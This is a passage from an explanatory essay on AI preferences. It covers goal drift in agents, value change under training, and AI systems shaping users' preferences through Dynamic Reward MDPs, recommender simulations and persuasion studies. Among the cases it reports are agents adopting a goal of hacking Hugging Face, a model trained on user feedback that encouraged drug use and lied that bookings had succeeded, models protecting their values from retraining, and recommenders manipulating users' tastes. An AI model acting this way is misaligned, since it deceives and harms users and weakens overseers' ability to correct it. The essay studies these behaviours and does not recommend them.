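| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict enough that if a better version wins 9 times out of 20 and a worse one wins 10, the result counts as a failure. But a model that ignores the differences and always gives the same answer passes. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same statement directly, the models chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time. They evidently have rough preferences in the right direction, but a single precise ranking describes those preferences less well than the earlier results suggested.

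A model's ranking of outcomes might also have little to do with what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that utilities fitted to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, promising that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

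Judges who did not know which piece was which preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since judges preferred the pieces written under a plain instruction to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. The models wrote worse when the cause was clearly harmful. They may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing is only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and the requests they refused.

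### Goal drift over long tasks

A deployed AI agent usually gets its goal from written instructions, which someone can replace by writing one sentence. The goal can also come from another AI agent. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave them that goal.

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned goal during a task. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes. The goal may be missing from the text the model is working from, or it may still be there but the model has lost track of which object it concerns. Both are more like forgetting than like a change in fundamental preferences.

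In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values through repeated conversations. Drift from the first two conversations was small. Gemma-4-E4B drifted most, in 6.4 per cent of its characters. But characters often ended up with different values from those the researchers had assigned.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also summarises nostalgebraist's 2025 argument that the "assistant" a model plays is an underspecified fictional character. On that view, a long conversation may fill in the character's values instead of changing them.

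Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how well agents hold a goal under pressure. Each model managed a fund's shares with instructions to maximise profit, while news articles and messages urged it to reduce emissions. Drift was scored from 0, if all the money was in shares that fit the instructions, to 1, if none of it was. Over 30 simulated quarters, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B stayed at or near 0, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

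The newer models did much worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from the assigned goal. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving away from that goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this across versions of the experiment. In another version, the researchers changed the instructions partway through from profit to emissions, and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Its goal seems too changeable in the first test and too fixed in the second. A tendency to continue whatever pattern the record contains could explain both results.

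Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), who designed the simulation, had already reported signs of such pattern-matching in *Technical Report*. The four models they tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) all drifted to some extent. With a simple instruction to maximise profit, the models' scores on a similar scale ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words.

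An AI system's drift from its instructions can also reveal a fixed preference. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming tasks. The instructions favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and the code contained comments in favour of the opposite. When GPT-5 mini's instructions favoured speed, it broke them increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task. When they favoured security, it drifted little. A lasting preference for security that the comments gradually activated would produce this pattern. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted in one experiment towards giving up users' privacy for more useful data.

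### What further training changes

Developers can also try to change a model's values directly. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's utilities to match those of a simulated assembly of American citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside its training.

Training can have large effects that are hard to see. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of a model after further training on different proportions of harmful material. With 75 per cent harmful material, the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by 21 percentage points when the model answered at once, but by only 5 points when it first wrote 256 tokens of reasoning. These figures do not show whether the immediate answers or the reasoned ones better represent what the model prefers.

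Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more likely to give a low rank to reversals of strong preferences. This is what we would expect from the argument for goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to infer behaviour from such rankings. In other experiments, however, some models have acted in ways that would help protect their existing values from retraining.

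## AI systems that can change the preferences they serve

Developers can retrain a model whose values they dislike, but the model may also change its users' values. Someone who talks to an assistant every day may come to want different things because of its responses. If the assistant's job is to give her what she wants, it can do that by changing what she wants as well as by helping her get it.

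*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and content with it, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

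### Dynamic Reward MDPs

In an ordinary MDP, nothing the agent does can change the reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of reward functions, one for each possible "cognitive state" θ of the person. Her cognitive state is whatever affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a can change θ as well as the state of the world s, so the transition probabilities become

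P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The result is a Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the same action can have several scores. Ordering Alice a burger might be worth −5 by the reward function she had when she gave her first instruction and 3 by the one she has now. Sometimes the differences don't matter. For example, every version of Alice wants a warning if she has left the oven on. But a Dynamic Reward MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The designers then have to choose an objective, a rule for judging policies, and in doing so they decide whose preferences count.

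The choice of objective also affects what an AI system does to a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. This includes changes that are side effects, not just those the system aims at. The definition depends on specifying what "doing nothing" means, which is hard for a news feed because it has to show something.

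### Scoring each step by current preferences

One natural objective is to score each step by the person's preferences at that step and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. A recommender system that maximises clicks over a long period does roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Their main example is a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If the system does nothing, Bob stays a non-believer or becomes one again. As a non-believer, he never wants to see the theories, even if he were to come to believe them. As a believer, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. The first showing therefore scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Suppose that being left alone is worth 10 per step to Bob while he is a non-believer. The table gives the totals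 for different horizons, meaning the number of steps the system adds up.

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. This is because the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores and also controls the standards he uses to give them, so the result holds even if nothing in its objective favors conspiracy theories.

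A defender of real-time reward could reply that the numbers must be wrong. If Bob dreads a lifetime of false beliefs, he should score the first showing far below −100, and the longer the horizon, the lower his score should be. But the believer could raise his own scores in response, and nothing in the model would stop the two from making their scores ever more extreme to outweigh each other.

The objective can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person at first rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, the person rates them 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. But over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher only because the influenced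 person gives both options higher numbers. As with Aneri's present and future selves, however, preferences alone do not put the two sets of numbers on a common scale.

### Serving the preferences a person starts with

The obvious remedy is to score every outcome by the person's initial preferences. The system then gets no credit for satisfying Bob's altered preferences, so it does not try to alter them. Developers do something similar if they learn a person's reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions.

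Parfit's reluctant poet shows how this can go wrong. In Carroll and colleagues' version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't writing, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. By his initial preferences, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step of that life scores −10 by the preferences he has while living it. So an objective that ignores changes in preference can still create an incentive to cause one, because living the life Derek initially wants makes him stop wanting it.

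Bricker gave weight to the earlier desire of the author who no longer wanted to publish his masterpiece, alongside the author's later desires. Someone could argue on similar grounds that Derek should get the life he chose, but the initial-reward objective goes further, because under it no amount of later misery could outweigh Derek's ambition.

The same objective can also prevent people from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function. The best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happened to lose interest, the system would win him back, whatever he then said he wanted. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy habits of thought might encourage those habits even after he would otherwise have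 begun to question them. Relearning the reward function every few months might not help, because a person the system has kept from changing will express the same preferences.

### Long and short horizons

Bob is safe when the system looks only two steps ahead, which suggests that making systems short-sighted might prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this idea for real-time reward. It covers finite, deterministic cases in which a person starts with one reward function and the system can permanently change it to another. If the long-run average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by a fixed margin, then every optimal policy includes the change when the horizon is long enough.

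The reason is that making the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every step that follows. If the change loses 1,000 in total and then gains 1 per step, the system comes out ahead after a thousand steps. So if a system can give someone tastes that are even slightly easier to satisfy than her present ones, the change increases total reward over a long enough horizon. The theorem applies to undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 per step forever is worth at most 10, so a change that loses more than that would never be worthwhile.

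But a short horizon can create influence incentives of its own. Suppose a reader who trusts a system's recommendations gets a value of 3 from clickbait and 2 from ordinary news, but a reader whom clickbait has just disappointed gets 0 from news. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. One that looks two steps ahead can compare 3 + 0 with 2 + 2 and calculate that clickbait lowers the total unless it is the last item. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon might also let a system find ways to make viewing addictive, which take many steps to work.

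How far ahead a system plans can also be unclear. A recommender might choose videos one at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Even though it chooses only one video, its prediction depends on what the system will show next. If the developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, each round improves the policy in the same way as a standard method for long-term planning. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, such a system ends up with the policy that is best for the whole session.

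### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table describes each one and the policy it favours in three cases: Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories; Derek, who starts out with his ambition; and a reader who starts out trusting the system. The system plans over several steps under every objective except myopic reward.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Reader |
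|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, those the person has then | Influence him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | At each step, those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
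| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, applied to the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
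| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight. But it lets a system do anything to a person who will approve of it afterwards, so the system gains by influencing Bob even with a horizon of one step. Derek's case is stranger because the assistant encourages him at every step except the last, so that he gives up poetry and regains his ambition just in time to approve of the years he spent writing. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training language models on human ratings. People compare answers after reading them, so flattery or leaving out awkward facts can earn a good rating.

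Natural shifts reward avoids lock-in because it takes into account that a patient would have outgrown his unhealthy habits of thought without the system. It still pushes Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether. That protects Bob and Derek, but it would leave a tutor or a therapy chatbot with little to do, because people often use these systems to change.

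Under privileged reward, the outcome depends on which function the designers select. The best-known candidate is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can observe what such people would want. Even the right function would not prevent all unwelcome influence, because satisfying it might turn the person into someone who hates the result, as with Derek.

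ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (UD) if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system must choose one for which no alternative scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer either career after taking it up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

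ParetoUD's weakness is that it gives each version of the person a veto. An addict who does not want treatment could block it, even if she would be grateful for it later. A version of Bob that only the system's own interference could produce also has a veto. In many cases these vetoes rule out every policy except doing nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. Their simple examples prove that each failure is possible, but not that it is common. The cases in the table also make the cautious objectives look better than they are, because the cautious choice, leaving someone alone or showing ordinary news, seems right in all three.

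### Why the formal model cannot choose

Doing nothing looks less attractive in the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she does not want it to. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

Carroll and colleagues give this case the same mathematical structure as Bob's: the actions have the same effects, and the rewards have the same values. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would be happy for it to nudge Diana. If they are right, an objective that depends only on the structure must be wrong about one of the cases, because it has to treat them alike. The designers could add whatever distinguishes the cases, such as whether the system misled the person. But they would need to know in advance which facts matter, and a system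 that gives advice on everything will meet cases they did not foresee.

Carroll and colleagues point out that state augmentation does not solve the problem either, because someone still has to decide what reward the single function assigns to the step that turns Bob into a believer. Evaluating that step by his preferences at that moment gives real-time reward, while using the preferences of another version of him gives a different objective.

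### Simulated users

Preferences are hard to observe directly, so the clearest demonstrations of influence incentives come from simulations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes were represented as points on a circle. The users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected to see. Users whose tastes were near either of two points on the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

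A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole run drove nearly everyone's tastes to one region. A myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers then trained a third system with a penalty for moving users away from two reference points, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows three scores for what users chose under each system.

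| Scored by | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system is the best of the three by engagement, the usual measure, but the worst by users' initial tastes, where it does slightly worse than nothing. The penalised system was trained to do well on the scores in the last two rows, so its success there is less informative than its engagement, which was about 30 per cent lower than the long-horizon system's. A company might be unwilling to accept that loss.

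Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. Random recommendations are also a doubtful stand-in for having no recommender, since people don't choose what to read at random. More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the system on a model of users learned only from what those users had seen and chosen. A company could collect such data without observing its users' tastes.

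In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal to do so, and telling others that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

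Most of these cases do not involve preference change. The model approves of what the user who longs for drugs already wants, and it leaves the user whose booking failed with a false belief. The closest case to Bob's involves people who are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, though they think a model could learn to identify the few real people who would respond this way.

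The available remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which should increase the reward for influencing users, but found no significant increase in harm over horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the theorem on long horizons.

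### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments on people mostly measure political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

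This is reassuring for anyone who fears that assistants will covertly change their users' politics. Velez and colleagues point out that people can leave a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracies. However, their covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when one particular subject came up. A system that steers what someone reads, or advises her on many subjects, from food to friendships, has more opportunities to influence her.

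AI systems are very persuasive when people do engage with them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive in text conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of British political opinions, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate shift in opinion was still present a month later. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has found comparable effects outside experiments, although every political campaign has access to the technology.

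An opinion about a policy is usually a derived preference. Someone who changes her mind about a tariff may care about prices and jobs as much as before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' advantage came largely from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. This suggests the systems persuade people mainly by changing what they believe. People could also donate more because they learn how much good their money does. None of these experiments shows an AI system changing what someone wants for its own sake, as the trainer does with Diana's liking for nudges.

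A system that serves people's stated wishes, though, may have only a derived preference to act on. Dynamic Reward MDPs do not separate the two kinds of preference, because θ includes beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that current methods for learning reward functions can separate them reliably. If a system made Alice believe that fast food was healthy, she would thank it, and her wish to be healthy would not have changed.

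The nearest real counterpart to Bob comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Unlike Bob the believer, who wants more of the same, these participants lost the added belief when they were later corrected. But the result closely resembles Bob's case in one respect. People whom the AI system had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated the system as more informative and more collaborative than people it had argued out of one, and they reported more trust in AI. A developer who trained a system on such ratings would be rewarding it for misleading people. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced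 their ability to promote the theories.

### Legitimate change

Most people want to be able to change their minds and don't mind some help, so the aim cannot be to prevent all influence on their preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of preference, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change that comes from thinking a case through is plausibly legitimate. If a person's answers vary because she has stopped considering all the information, the system should arguably keep to the preferences she formed when she did consider it. Developers could give more weight to recent answers when a change is legitimate and use methods that resist random error when it is not. But they would have to know why her answers changed, which they often cannot tell from the answers alone.

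Another test is how the influence works. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses this process through deception. The assistant that keeps Alice content by misleading her fails this test. The test is less helpful with Diana, who is nudged rather than given an argument, or with a music student who comes to love symphonies by hearing a lot of them. Much of what people value came to them through exposure and habit, and they would not disown it for that reason. Reasons that a person can inspect may also be false, and the person may have no practical way to check them.

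Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often differently in different contexts, and that expected utility theory does not settle which preferences are acceptable. In their view, learning a reward function makes sense only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. Otherwise, a system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A system with a limited job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant.

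This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently, although their cases have the same formal structure. A personal trainer's job includes urging people to exercise when they don't feel like it, but a news service should not turn its readers into conspiracy theorists. Norms can restrict the means of influence as well as the result. For example, a therapist should not encourage a patient's drug use to earn his gratitude, even if the gratitude would be sincere.

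But roles often don't settle hard cases. A good assistant respects its user's present wishes and also keeps its promises to her, so it cannot decide from its role alone whether to order Alice's fast food. Norms developed for human professionals may also suit AI systems badly, because a popular chatbot could subtly steer millions of people in the same direction, whereas a human therapist who steers patients affects only a few dozen.

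Norms can change too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) attributes changes in values to cultural drift, new generations and sudden shifts in conditions. It criticises developers for treating values as static, either by fixing one set of values for everyone or by aiming a personalised assistant at whatever its user currently seems to want. An agreed code of conduct would avoid relying on one user's current wants, but it could still fix one set of values for everyone. If people revised the code regularly, AI systems might influence the revisions, just as they can influence one person's preferences. Negotiation among many people would at least make this harder, because a system would have to change the minds of people with different interests who can argue with one another.

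*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should address how preferences form and change, since aligning a system with someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. A company could easily test whether its recommender narrows people's tastes, as the 2022 simulation did, and tell users what it finds. Deciding which changes to prevent is harder. If the company promotes only the changes it considers improvements, it is choosing a privileged reward function for its users. Asking users afterwards whether they are glad to have changed doesn't settle the question either, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will say yes.
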